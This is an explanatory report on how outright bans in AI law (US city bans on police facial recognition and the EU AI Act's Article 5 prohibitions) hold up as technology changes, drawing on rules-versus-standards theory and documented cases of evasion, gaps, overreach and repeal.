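# How bright-line prohibitions in AI law hold up as capabilities change

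## What a bright-line prohibition is and how it can fail

Most law on artificial intelligence (AI) imposes duties, such as requiring companies to test their systems, keep records, or tell customers that they are talking to a machine. A smaller body of law forbids certain uses outright. Since 2019 a number of US cities have barred their police from using facial recognition, the European Union has banned ten practices across its single market, and Chinese regulators have forbidden anyone to make fake news with deepfake tools. Lawmakers write such a ban around a practice as they know it at the time, but the technology then changes, sometimes within months, while the wording stays the same. Some bans still prevent the harm they were written to prevent, while others end up applying to very little, or to people nobody meant to stop.

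A bright-line prohibition bans a described practice altogether, so a court or regulator decides a case by asking whether the facts fit the description. The usual alternative is a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, which leaves the judgment to whoever applies it. The choice between them is much older than AI and is easiest to see in road traffic law.

### A speed limit against "drive with care"

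In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Schauer (1991) compared two instructions to a police officer. Under the first, she must ticket every driver who exceeds 55 miles per hour, and nobody else. She has to measure speeds, but she does not choose the limit and cannot excuse a driver who had an empty road and good brakes. Under the second, she must "ensure safe driving", so she decides nearly everything that matters.

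Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes rules from standards by whether lawmakers settle the law's content before people act or courts settle it afterwards. A speed limit takes more work to write than a requirement to drive carefully, because lawmakers must find out in advance what speed is dangerous on each type of road. The requirement to drive carefully is harder to apply, because drivers have to guess what a judge would consider careful and judges have to decide afresh in each case. Drivers also find a posted limit easier to learn, so they are more likely to follow it. Rules therefore work better where the same conduct recurs often in much the same form, and standards where cases are few and varied.

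AI fits awkwardly into this scheme. Call centres use emotion-reading software in much the same way each time, which favours a rule, but vendors may change the technique within a few years. Legislators then have to do the work of writing the rule again or leave the old one in place, whereas a judge who applies a standard updates it while deciding the case. Kaplow also distinguished how early a command gets its content from how detailed it is. A speed limit that varies with the weather and the vehicle's weight is complicated but still a rule, and so is a ban on an AI practice, even with a page of exceptions.

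Every rule generalises, so every rule fits some cases badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is what lawyers call over-inclusive, because it keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive, because it lets some reckless adults drive. On Schauer's account, officials have a rule only if they follow it even where it fits badly; if they set it aside whenever doing so better served its purpose, it would be only a rule of thumb. DeCew, reviewing his book on the subject, noted that he does not regard the misfit as a defect, though it raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it. Schauer adds that even a perfect fit may fail in circumstances "neither imagined nor imaginable when the rule was originally crafted". Such circumstances arise routinely for rules about software, but rarely for speed limits.

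Under a "no dogs" rule, an official can admit a guide dog more easily than she can turn away a bear. Schauer observes that an official who waives a rule seems to assert less authority than one who extends it to things the legislature left out, though he concedes that this depends on which misuse of official power one fears more. Courts are especially wary of extending a rule that carries a punishment. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), which Schauer (2008) discusses in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, the Supreme Court held that a stolen aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a federal theft statute. The statute covered aircraft only after Congress amended it. For the same reason, an AI ban that turns out too narrow will usually stay too narrow until lawmakers amend it.

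Few laws are purely bright-line rules or purely open-ended standards, and Schauer treats the difference as a continuum. The EU's ban on manipulative AI, for example, applies only where a system "appreciably" impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", so a regulator has to judge both the impairment and the harm.

### Triggers

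A prohibition applies when certain facts, called triggers, are present. A trigger may be a technique, a kind of data, a place, an actor, an intent or a harm. Most bans require several triggers together, so someone can avoid the ban by removing just one. For example, "police may not use facial recognition" has three triggers: the actor (police), the act (use) and the technique (facial recognition).

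A ban on facial recognition searches by a city's police can fail because it covers only searches run by the city's own officers. A detective with a photograph can ask a shopping centre's security firm, or a police force in the next county, to run the search and send back a name.

The technique is facial recognition. Software that tracks a person across cameras by build, clothing or gait does much the same job without processing the face.

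The word "use" may create more loopholes than any other word in the ban. A ban on use doesn't cover buying the software or keeping it installed for emergencies, and a department can argue that it doesn't cover reading a report from someone else's system either. If the ban covers only live use, officers can record the street and search the footage an hour later.

The drafters of the EU's AI Act, which contains the Union's list of bans, anticipated much of this. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows how they closed several loopholes in the ban on live identification by police. The definition of law enforcement includes activities that others carry out "on their behalf". The ban applies to identification from biometric data, meaning personal data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological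 or behavioural characteristics, so it covers gait and voice as well as faces. "Real-time" identification includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention", but the text doesn't specify how long a short delay is, so that part of the ban has become a standard. The Act bans both sale and use for most practices on its list, but only use for live identification, as García Majado (2025) points out in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*. She finds no clear reason for the difference.

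Wider wording can ban harmless uses. A ban on "any software that recognises people", for example, would stop an officer from unlocking her own phone with her face. The Act's drafters avoided this by defining one-to-one verification separately from identification.

Besides the triggers in each ban, others apply to the whole law. The AI Act covers only an "AI system", roughly a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and those developed solely for scientific research. The same cameras and software can therefore fall under the ban when a police force uses them against crime and outside it when an intelligence service uses them exclusively for national security.

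A drafter can try to avoid the problem by prohibiting an effect instead of naming a technique. "No one may track a person through public places without a warrant" is capability-agnostic because it applies whatever technique is used. The rule still applies if the tracker switches from face recognition to gait recognition. But someone then has to decide what counts as tracking, and lawyers have long disagreed over whether such technology-neutral wording works better than naming the tool.

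### How a ban fails

A ban is durable if it stays in force and keeps catching the harm it targets as techniques change, without much overreach. It can fail in six ways: evasion, gaps, obsolescence, overreach, non-enforcement and removal.

Evasion means reaching the banned result through a method, actor or label that the text does not cover, as when the detective sends the photograph to the next county. It may be lawful, and the people who do it may not see it as evasion.

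A list of prohibitions has a gap when it leaves out a harm of the same kind as those it covers, so people can cause that harm without evading any rule. García Majado's example is the EU ban on inferring emotions, which covers only workplaces and schools. Lawmakers justified the ban by the software's poor reliability and the imbalance of power between the people who use it and the people it is used on. Both reasons also apply at border posts and in police stations. The European Parliament tried to include those settings, but the final text leaves them out.

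A ban becomes obsolete when its trigger no longer identifies the practice that causes the harm. This partly happened to a California law on using phones while driving, which took effect in 2008. Its drafters wrote it around hands-free "listening and talking", which was most of what drivers then did with a phone. In 2014 a state appeals court threw out the case against a driver who had been checking a map on his phone, because he was neither listening nor talking. In 2016 the legislature rewrote the rule so that it depended on whether the driver was holding the device.

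A prohibition overreaches when it catches harmless or valuable conduct that its drafters did not have in mind, as with the guide dog. Schauer's article on vehicles in the park discusses the classic cases, including a surgeon who performs an emergency operation where the law forbids drawing blood in the streets, and a traveller who nods off while waiting for a late train in a station that bans sleeping to keep homeless people out. Schauer thinks the sleeper is a better example than the most famous one, the philosopher Lon Fuller's army truck on a pedestal in a park that bans vehicles. The traveller is clearly asleep, but one can dispute whether a truck that has become a war memorial is still a vehicle. Many of the terms in AI law are closer to "vehicle" than to "sleep", which gives a sympathetic judge some room to read them narrowly. Even so, a flat ban on imitating a real person's voice would,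 on its face, stop a patient who has lost the power of speech from using a copy of her own voice.

A ban can also go unenforced because no authority has the staff, evidence or will to apply it. The EU's list of prohibited practices began to apply in February 2025, but the provisions on national authorities and fines did not apply until August of that year. According to the Act's preamble, the prohibitions would take full effect only once governance and enforcement were in place. Non-enforcement is hard to study because a regulator may have brought no cases either because the ban deters everyone or because nobody has looked for violations.

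A prohibition can also fail by being removed. Courts strike bans down, often on free-speech grounds in the United States. Legislatures repeal them or narrow them until little is left, and a higher legislature can override a lower one.

Fixing one of these failures often causes another. If drafters widen a trigger to stop evasion, the prohibition may overreach, which gives opponents their best argument for removing it.

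### Three legal systems

In the EU, the bans form a closed list in Article 5 of the AI Act. The Act is a regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies in every member state without the need for national laws. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 with four bans. According to García Majado, the list grew to eight, mostly at the insistence of the European Parliament, before negotiators agreed on the text in December 2023. These eight have applied since 2 February 2025. An amending law, whose official text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and added two more. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026).

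| Point of Article 5(1) | Banned practice | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating or deceiving people so as to distort their decisions, with significant harm | 2021 proposal, subliminal techniques only |
| (b) | Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation to distort behaviour, with significant harm | 2021 proposal |
| (ba) | Making realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent | 2026 amendment |
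| (bb) | Making child sexual abuse material | 2026 amendment |
| (c) | Scoring people on social behaviour or personality, leading to unjustified or out-of-context ill-treatment | 2021 proposal, public authorities only |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Added in negotiation |
| (e) | Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Added in negotiation |
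| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Added in negotiation |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Added in negotiation |
| (h) | Live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions | 2021 proposal |

The bans apply mainly to providers, which put AI systems on the market or into service, and deployers, which use them professionally. García Majado describes the list as lawmakers' irrebuttable presumption that these practices, as the Act describes them, currently have no use compatible with fundamental rights. A company whose system fits the description therefore cannot argue in its defence that its version is harmless. It risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of annual turnover, according to the advocacy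 group AlgorithmWatch (2025).

Two days after the bans began to apply, the Commission published its interpretation of them in the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also writes that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

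China has no single list of AI prohibitions. Its prohibitions are in departmental rules, which rank below national statutes and the regulations of the State Council, the central government. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issues most of the rules on AI together with other ministries, such as those for industry and public security. It has issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms, for deep synthesis (the Chinese legal term for techniques that generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes) and for generative AI. Each set combines a few outright bans with many duties on the companies that run the services. The CAC can issue or replace these rules quickly because it needs no vote in the legislature, but a departmental rule may not add to citizens' duties without a basis in some higher law.

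The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 5. Its bans come from state legislatures and city councils, and the type of law largely determines which actors a ban covers. A city ordinance on police technology typically binds the city's own departments but not county, state or federal agencies operating in the same area, and the state legislature can usually override it. A state statute can cover private companies and individuals. Depending on its wording, a prosecutor, the state attorney general or an injured person brings the case. All of these laws must comply with the federal constitution, especially the First Amendment when a ban affects speech or images, and Congress can override them.

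## American bans on police facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first city in the United States to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. Other cities followed, several in the months after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to bar their police from using the technology, according to an industry association's count reported in the Washington Post (MacMillan 2024).

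Supporters of the bans had different worries. The city council of Jackson, Mississippi, wrote that the software misidentified people of colour, women and children. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) describes a 2019 federal study which found that some algorithms were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people than white men. The coalition behind San Francisco's ban worried more about software that worked. In a statement published by the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*, it warned that the technology would have "radically and massively expanded" the government's power to track people. Better algorithms should mean fewer wrongful arrests, but they also make it easier to track everyone.

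### Whom the bans bind

Like most city ordinances on police technology, San Francisco's ban binds only the city's own departments. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, a department may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition on software or devices that the city issues, or any information obtained from it. The ban therefore covers buying the technology or keeping it unused, as well as using it. The code defines facial recognition as an automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify someone "based on an individual's face". The ban does not apply to federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port.

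Read literally, the word "verify" in the ban meant that no department could keep a phone that unlocks by face. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) loosened the ban in December 2019. A department may now own a device with built-in facial recognition if it bought the device for some other purpose, cannot delete the feature and does not use it. The ordinance also weakened enforcement by letting people affected by a violation sue only if the city fails to correct it within 30 days of a written notice. That may work against an ongoing programme, but a department can presumably correct a single past search by promising not to repeat it.

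Other cities left wider exceptions. Reporters at the news site The Markup examined 17 bans in early 2021 for *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*. Officials in six of the cities said that police could still receive results from facial recognition run by others. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and technology run by another government body, and Boston, Madison in Wisconsin and Alameda in California adopted similar wording. Madison's police thought they could also use results from businesses. Police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, would accept results from other agencies but not from businesses. The police chief of neighbouring Northampton said police there could use results from both, but Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that the city's law has no exceptions and forbids staff to spend any time on facial recognition.

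Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh councillor, voted for his city's ban under protest. He told his colleagues that the city's police were already searching through Pennsylvania's state system, which the council did not control. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts saw some sense in exempting results from outside systems. Police often cannot tell how a tip arose, and Crockford feared they would ignore a ban that covered such tips.

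Portland, Oregon, passed the widest ban in September 2020. City bureaus may not use facial recognition or direct anyone else to use it for them, according to the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that campaigns against federal power. A second ordinance forbids businesses to use it in places open to the public. Amazon lobbied the city for the first time over that measure, and Oregon's bankers asked for an exception so they could give police evidence of robberies.

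### Searches by neighbouring forces

MacMillan found that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them. San Francisco's police reported five such searches to the Board of Supervisors, none of which produced a match. Two officers had asked a regional intelligence centre to help identify suspects in robberies, assaults and stabbings in 2020 and 2021, and one of them had also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City.

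Austin's council tried to prevent its police from relying on facial recognition searches run by other agencies. Its 2020 resolution bars city employees from using "information obtained" from the technology, unless the city manager approves it because of an imminent threat. Austin officers nevertheless received the results of at least 13 searches from the police in Leander, a suburb 30 miles to the north. Leander subscribed to Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of photographs from social media and other websites. In at least six cases Austin officers explicitly asked for the search, and one detective told the Leander officer who ran most of the searches that the robbery unit had recommended him. Some of the searches appear to have found the right man, and in one case prosecutors later charged him with aggravated assault.

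San Francisco's police spokesman said that the requests for searches broke the city's ordinance, and Austin's said that nobody had authorised them. The San Francisco department faced no consequences from the city. In both cities the wording of the ban appears to have covered what the police did, so the failure was mostly in enforcement.

San Francisco's code is a little less clear than the city spokesman's admission suggests. It covers information from facial recognition "on City-issued software", and the software in Daly City is not San Francisco's. But the code also excuses a department that receives results unintentionally, if it did not ask for them and logs them, and that exception would be unnecessary if all results from outside were lawful.

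The excuse leaves room for officers to get facial recognition results that they have not asked for but can expect. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan that the police sent flyers with suspects' pictures to agencies around the Bay Area, which might run the pictures through their own software and send back a name. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". In one case from 2020, though, the regional intelligence centre used facial recognition to find a name and sent it in reply to a police bulletin. Its director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that his staff run a search whenever they get an identification request. The police said that several officers had already recognised the man.

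The figures of five and 13 are minimums. Investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports, and because they treat a match as a lead, not evidence, prosecutors in most places don't have to tell the defendant about it. San Francisco's number comes from the department's own disclosure, and Austin's comes from documents and sources the newspaper happened to obtain.

### A private camera network in New Orleans

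New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020, after its police admitted that they had hidden their use of it from the council for years (Electronic Privacy Information Center, 2022). In 2022 the council replaced the ban with a rule that let officers request searches when investigating certain violent crimes. Trained examiners at a state facility had to run each search, and according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, several had to agree independently before they reported a match. Using the technology as a "surveillance tool" remained prohibited.

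By then a private system was already running. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. It collects video from about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, whose owners pay for the connection. In 2022 Lagarde added live facial recognition, which about 200 of the cameras can now perform. According to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), the cameras compare passers-by with a "hot list" of roughly 250 people, and a computer voice alerts the staff to a match. Some people on the list are wanted by the authorities. Lagarde has added others on his own initiative because he thinks they are involved in serious crime.

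Police officers who had installed the group's app received the person's location on their phones. The council's safeguards did not affect these alerts because, as The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* points out, the rules were written for searches by the police. No examiner checked the match, and nobody had to show that the case involved a violent crime. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests.

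The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 because she thought they might break the ordinance. Lagarde kept sending the department what he called "unsolicited" tips, and he told Axios that he still sent matches to state police and federal agencies (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). Two councillors had proposed a new ordinance to authorise the arrangement, but one withdrew the proposal that August.

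Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, reports that officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025, seven months after the announced pause, so that he could find suspects on his network. The evidence is a set of emails that a privacy researcher, Matthew Wollenweber, obtained through public records requests. One officer wanted footage of a man before a robbery, which meant reconstructing his movements from recordings. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the system, and he concedes that he has no proof of requests after November, the date of the last records Wollenweber had received. Project NOLA was still operating when Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* described it in the summer of 2026.

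The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaints against the officers, saying that sending a photograph to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition. San Francisco's wording would have made that defence much harder, because it excuses a department for holding a result only if the department did not ask for it.

People disagree about who should own such a system. Lagarde argues that his is more accountable than a public one because any host who loses trust in him can unplug the camera. Kirkpatrick replies that a city cannot protect privacy through a private business, and wants it to build its own network. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana fears that state or federal agencies would take over a city network. The council has approved neither version, and in Whittington's view the city has "defaulted to a private model".

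### Tracking people without their faces

Each of these searches still compared faces, but Track, a product of the video analytics company Veritone, does not. An investigator specifies a body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing or accessories, and the software finds people who match and assembles a timeline of one person's movements across cameras. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) reported that 400 customers used it, including police departments and universities. Ryan Steelberg, Veritone's chief executive, said the company began by asking how to help investigators "if we're not allowed to track people's faces".

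A search for a red coat and a large build falls outside San Francisco's definition because it doesn't depend on an individual's face. Laws that refer to "biometric data" might reach further, but lawyers disagree about what the phrase covers. Nathan Wessler of the ACLU says it usually means lasting characteristics, such as faces, gait and fingerprints, and that body size is a borderline case. He also doubts the distinction matters much to the person on the video. If somebody wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter, he says, following them across many cameras is "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

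Track has limits that facial recognition does not. It can follow a person through footage, but it cannot identify a stranger unless police link the footage to another record, and tracking is harder when the person changes clothes. In May 2025 it ran only on recorded video, though Steelberg expected a live version within a year. It is unclear whether any police department has used Track to get around a ban. MIT Technology Review could not establish whether places with bans were using it, and Veritone's general manager for the public sector described it as a way to sort through video faster.

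Some drafters anticipated this problem. New Orleans's 2020 ordinance banned "characteristic tracking software" along with facial recognition. San Francisco put its ban inside a broader chapter that requires departments to get the supervisors' approval for any new surveillance technology. That requirement should cover a product like Track, whatever it measures. In March 2024, however, voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use a new tool for up to a year before submitting a policy for it, and keep using it afterwards unless the supervisors vote the policy down.

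Several councils have since focused on approval procedures and on tools other than facial recognition. Urbana, Illinois, began requiring council approval for new police technology in August 2026 (WAND, *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*). In September, a committee of the Maui County Council voted seven to one to advance limits on number plate readers but deferred a bill on facial recognition. The local police do not yet use facial recognition (Maui Now, *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill*, 2026). San Diego's council voted in November to remove the city's plate readers and camera-equipped streetlights (Hindmon and Rusch, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, 2026).

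### Repeals, and federal agents

Lawmakers have also undone bans. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's specific approval, and a year later it allowed the technology again for listed purposes. New Orleans reversed its ban after less than two years, at the mayor's request.

San Francisco's ban remains in the city code, but Proposition E may have narrowed it. The measure exempts police cameras and drones from the whole chapter that contains the ban, so long as other chapters of the code confirm the exemption. *SFPD Skirting SF's Facial Recognition Ban* (2024), an article in the local news outlet SFist, takes this to mean that police may fly drones with facial recognition. The ban's defenders can argue that it still applies because it begins with the words "Notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter".

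City bans never applied to federal agencies, but for years those agencies did little facial recognition on the street. That changed with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to scan the faces of people they meet. Agents had used it more than 100,000 times, according to a January 2026 lawsuit cited in The Week's *ICE's facial scanning is the tip of the surveillance iceberg*.

Minneapolis passed one of the stricter bans in February 2021. The Tenth Amendment Center (2021) noted that it covers information derived from the technology and agreements with third parties, which would stop the police from searching through vendors such as Clearview AI. During the federal immigration crackdown in the city, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used Clearview and Mobile Fortify, and used such technologies to identify immigrants and track citizens who had protested, according to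 officials cited in the Star Tribune's *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are*. In the City of Portland's *Update on ICE in Portland*, a councillor's office acknowledged that federal agents had also used facial recognition on people there, despite the city's ban.

ICE has since extended the same kind of tool to local officers. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) describes an app for police who make immigration arrests for ICE, under a programme that about 1,300 police agencies have joined. The app compares a face with more than 250 million government records, and the government keeps the photograph for 15 years. These officers work for both a town and ICE. A ban on facial recognition by city staff would seem to cover them, but they could argue that a ban worded like San Francisco's, which refers to software that the city issues, does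 not. A city can stay out of the programme unless its state requires it to join.

Only Congress could restrain the federal agencies by statute. In September 2026, five members reintroduced a bill that would stop those agencies acquiring facial recognition systems and make some grants to states conditional on matching bans (Mills 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Congress did not pass the earlier versions. But federal funding has mostly encouraged police technology. Also in September 2026, New Orleans became the latest city to refuse a share of a $300 million programme for high-tech policing (Ludwig 2026, *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police*).

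### How much the bans hold back

Reporters have documented few evasions of the bans compared with the number of searches police run where no ban applies. Minneapolis officers searched the county's facial recognition system 237 times in the five years before their city's ban, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*. In Austin, which has about twice as many people, the Washington Post found 13 searches in roughly three and a half years after the ban. Even if the true number is several times higher, an officer who must find a willing colleague in another town will probably search less often than one who has the software herself.

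Live facial recognition is rarer still. Stanley regards New Orleans as the first real attempt to introduce it in an American city since 2001, when police in Tampa, Florida, tried it in a busy neighbourhood and identified no one on their list. Three small jurisdictions had bought a few such cameras, but two of them quickly backed off. Chicago and Detroit paid for similar technology but never switched it on because they expected public opposition. The bans cannot explain most of this, since the great majority of American cities never passed one. Stanley attributes it to the public finding live scanning unacceptable. The same hostility probably produced the bans.

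Police chiefs can now cite successes with facial recognition that Tampa never had. According to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*, Kirkpatrick told the New Orleans council that real-time alerts had been useful after the Bourbon Street attack on 1 January 2025 and again that May, when ten men escaped from the city's jail and Project NOLA's cameras tracked one of them. Charlie Baker, then governor of Massachusetts, made a similar case after the January 2021 Capitol riot, when investigators had thousands of faces on video and few names. Supporters of Project NOLA also credit it with part of the fall in the city's crime, but crime fell over the same years in many cities without such cameras.

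## EU limits on live face recognition, crime prediction and face scraping

The EU's ban on live facial recognition applies to police nationwide in nearly every member state (Denmark has an opt-out, and Ireland a partial one), so a detective cannot get around it by asking the next town to run the search, as some American officers did. But the ban covers only searches made in "real time", as a crowd passes. Police may search a recording of the same crowd later, under looser rules. Two other bans in Article 5 also depend on a qualifying word. Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime "solely" from a profile, or to build a facial recognition database by "untargeted" scraping, which means copying faces in bulk from the internet or CCTV.

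### What counts as live identification

Point (h) applies when police, or someone acting for them, use a remote biometric identification system in real time, in a publicly accessible space, for law enforcement. A system is "remote" if it identifies people without their active involvement, usually from a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. On the European Commission's reading, cameras on the ceiling of a metro station are remote, but a ticket gate that reads the face of a passenger who steps up to it is not. Shops, stadiums and trains count as publicly accessible regardless of who owns them or whether visitors need a ticket, but prisons, border crossing points and online spaces do not.

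The ban covers a shopping centre that scans for shoplifters at the request of the police, but not one that does so on its own account. The Commission adds that a private operator acts "on behalf of" the police only if the police instruct it on all major aspects and supervise it. A network like Project NOLA, whose owner sends police tips they have not requested, would therefore probably escape point (h). Data protection law would be a bigger obstacle in Europe. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, formally warned a supermarket that wanted to scan customers' faces to prevent shoplifting.

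The Act does not say how long a short delay may be, so the Commission proposes that a search stops being live, at the latest, when the person is likely to have left the place where the camera recorded them. Software that checks visitors as they enter a concert works live. If something happens at the concert and police later run the same software on the footage, the search is no longer live. An officer who secretly photographs someone with a phone and immediately searches a database may be breaking the ban, depending on the circumstances.

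### Exceptions and permissions

In June 2023 the European Parliament backed a full ban on live biometric surveillance, but the deal reached that December allowed exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*. Police may now use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects and convicted offenders if the offence is one of 16 listed types and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but not burglary or shoplifting.

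Even then, police must be looking for someone in particular. They may not scan a festival crowd against a list of wanted people in the hope that some of them turn up. The Commission would allow the scan if officers had a photograph of one man wanted for drug trafficking and reason to believe he would be there. It also rules out scanning from a police van outside a football stadium with a broad watchlist that has no link to the match, although the list probably includes people for whom a live search would be legal. The rule is looser for terrorism, where officers need not know who will carry out an attack so long as they have a database of the terrorist group's members.

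Police can use these exceptions only if their member state passes its own law, which may allow fewer uses than the Act but not more. The force must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance, with limits on time, area and the people sought. In an emergency, officers may start without approval and apply within 24 hours, but if refused, they must stop and delete all the data and results. The Commission argues, based on EU case law on other subjects, that a prosecutor who supervises the investigation is not independent enough to give approval.

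Installing the equipment requires no such approval. A city may put cameras capable of facial recognition outside places of worship, pharmacies and gay bars without breaching Article 5, as long as nobody uses them to identify passers-by indiscriminately. A future government that wanted live surveillance would already have the cameras and would only need to change or ignore the law.

### Searching the recording

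Identification after the event is "high-risk" under the Act, so it is lawful but comes with duties. The European Commission's online edition of *Article 26* contains the main ones. Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The offence can be of any kind, and no national law has to permit the search first. An administrative body may give the authorisation if its decision is binding and open to review by a court, but the text does not require that body to be independent.

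Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect if they have objective facts directly linked to the offence. This may well be the most common reason for a search, as when a shop's camera has recorded a thief and officers want his name. But Article 26 forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of a crime or a missing person.

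These duties do not yet apply, because the July 2026 amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In the meantime, police must follow national law and the EU directive on data protection in policing, which allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

One of the Commission's examples shows the difference between a ban and a necessity test. A man organises a street protest without notifying the city, an offence punishable by up to six months in prison. Police compare footage from street and metro cameras with photographs on social media. Article 5 does not forbid this, but in a footnote the Commission doubts that the search is strictly necessary. It cites *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), in which the European Court of Human Rights found Russia's use of facial recognition against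 a peaceful protester, both live and on recordings, disproportionate. The protester in the example would therefore have to rely on the necessity test, which a court would apply after police had already identified him.

The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for treating live searches more severely than later ones. The first, which still holds, is that officers act on a live match at once, with little chance to check it, so a mistake leads to an innocent person being stopped in the street. The second is that live scanning makes people feel constantly watched and discourages them from joining demonstrations, but someone deciding whether to march has as much to fear from a search the following week.

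Cost used to limit searches of stored video, because police had to pay officers to watch it and so had reason to save the effort for serious cases. Software can now convert each face into a searchable template as the camera records it, then search footage from many cameras in seconds. A search of stored video may reveal more about a person than a live search, because it can show where she has been for as long as the city keeps its recordings, rather than only where she is now. The Commission acknowledges that the same devices increasingly do both kinds of search, so that only the timing distinguishes them.

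Suppose police have a photograph of a known suspect and want to find him in the footage from one camera outside a railway station. Their national law allows live searches in every case the Act permits.

| When police search | If they suspect burglary | If they suspect murder |
|---|---|---|
| Live, as he walks past | Banned | Lawful with prior approval, or approval sought within 24 hours if urgent |
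| An hour later, while he is still in the station | Probably banned, as a short delay | Probably the same rules as a live search |
| An hour later, after he has left by train | Lawful; from December 2027 police must seek approval within 48 hours | The same as for burglary |
| A month later | The same as an hour later, after he has left | The same as for burglary |

After an hour, the officers may not know which rule applies to them. Under the Commission's test, they would have to judge whether the man is likely to have left, and a force that waits for the platform to clear faces a duty to file a request instead of a flat ban. A force could also search every camera in the city once an hour and know roughly where he was all day. The Act's wording on short delays is meant to prevent such evasion, and a court might well treat the hourly searches as live, but no court has yet had to decide.

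### Hungary's law on banned marches

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed amendments within 24 hours and without public debate. The amendments banned assemblies that breach the child protection law's prohibition on "depicting or promoting homosexuality", which in practice meant Pride marches, and made attendance an infraction, a minor offence punishable by a fine. They also let the authorities use facial recognition to identify suspects in any infraction case. Previously the authorities could do so only for infractions that carried a custodial sentence. *Legal analysis*, by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, notes that the new power would extend to jaywalking.

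Hungary's Institute for Forensic Sciences runs the system, which holds face templates made from identity card, passport and driving licence photographs. In the standard procedure, two experts must independently agree on a match. For infractions, police can send a still image directly to the system and receive codes for the five closest matches. They then choose which of the five may be the suspect.

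EDRi argues that this amounts to live identification. An officer could film a march, upload a frame and have a name while the marcher was still in the street, and the law does not require the police to wait. But EDRi was assuming that officers could connect during a demonstration, and had filed a freedom of information request to find out. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, also thought it would plainly prohibit live recognition at Pride (quoted in Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*). A Commission spokesperson was more guarded, telling Euronews (2025) that the answer depended on whether police ran the software live or afterwards.

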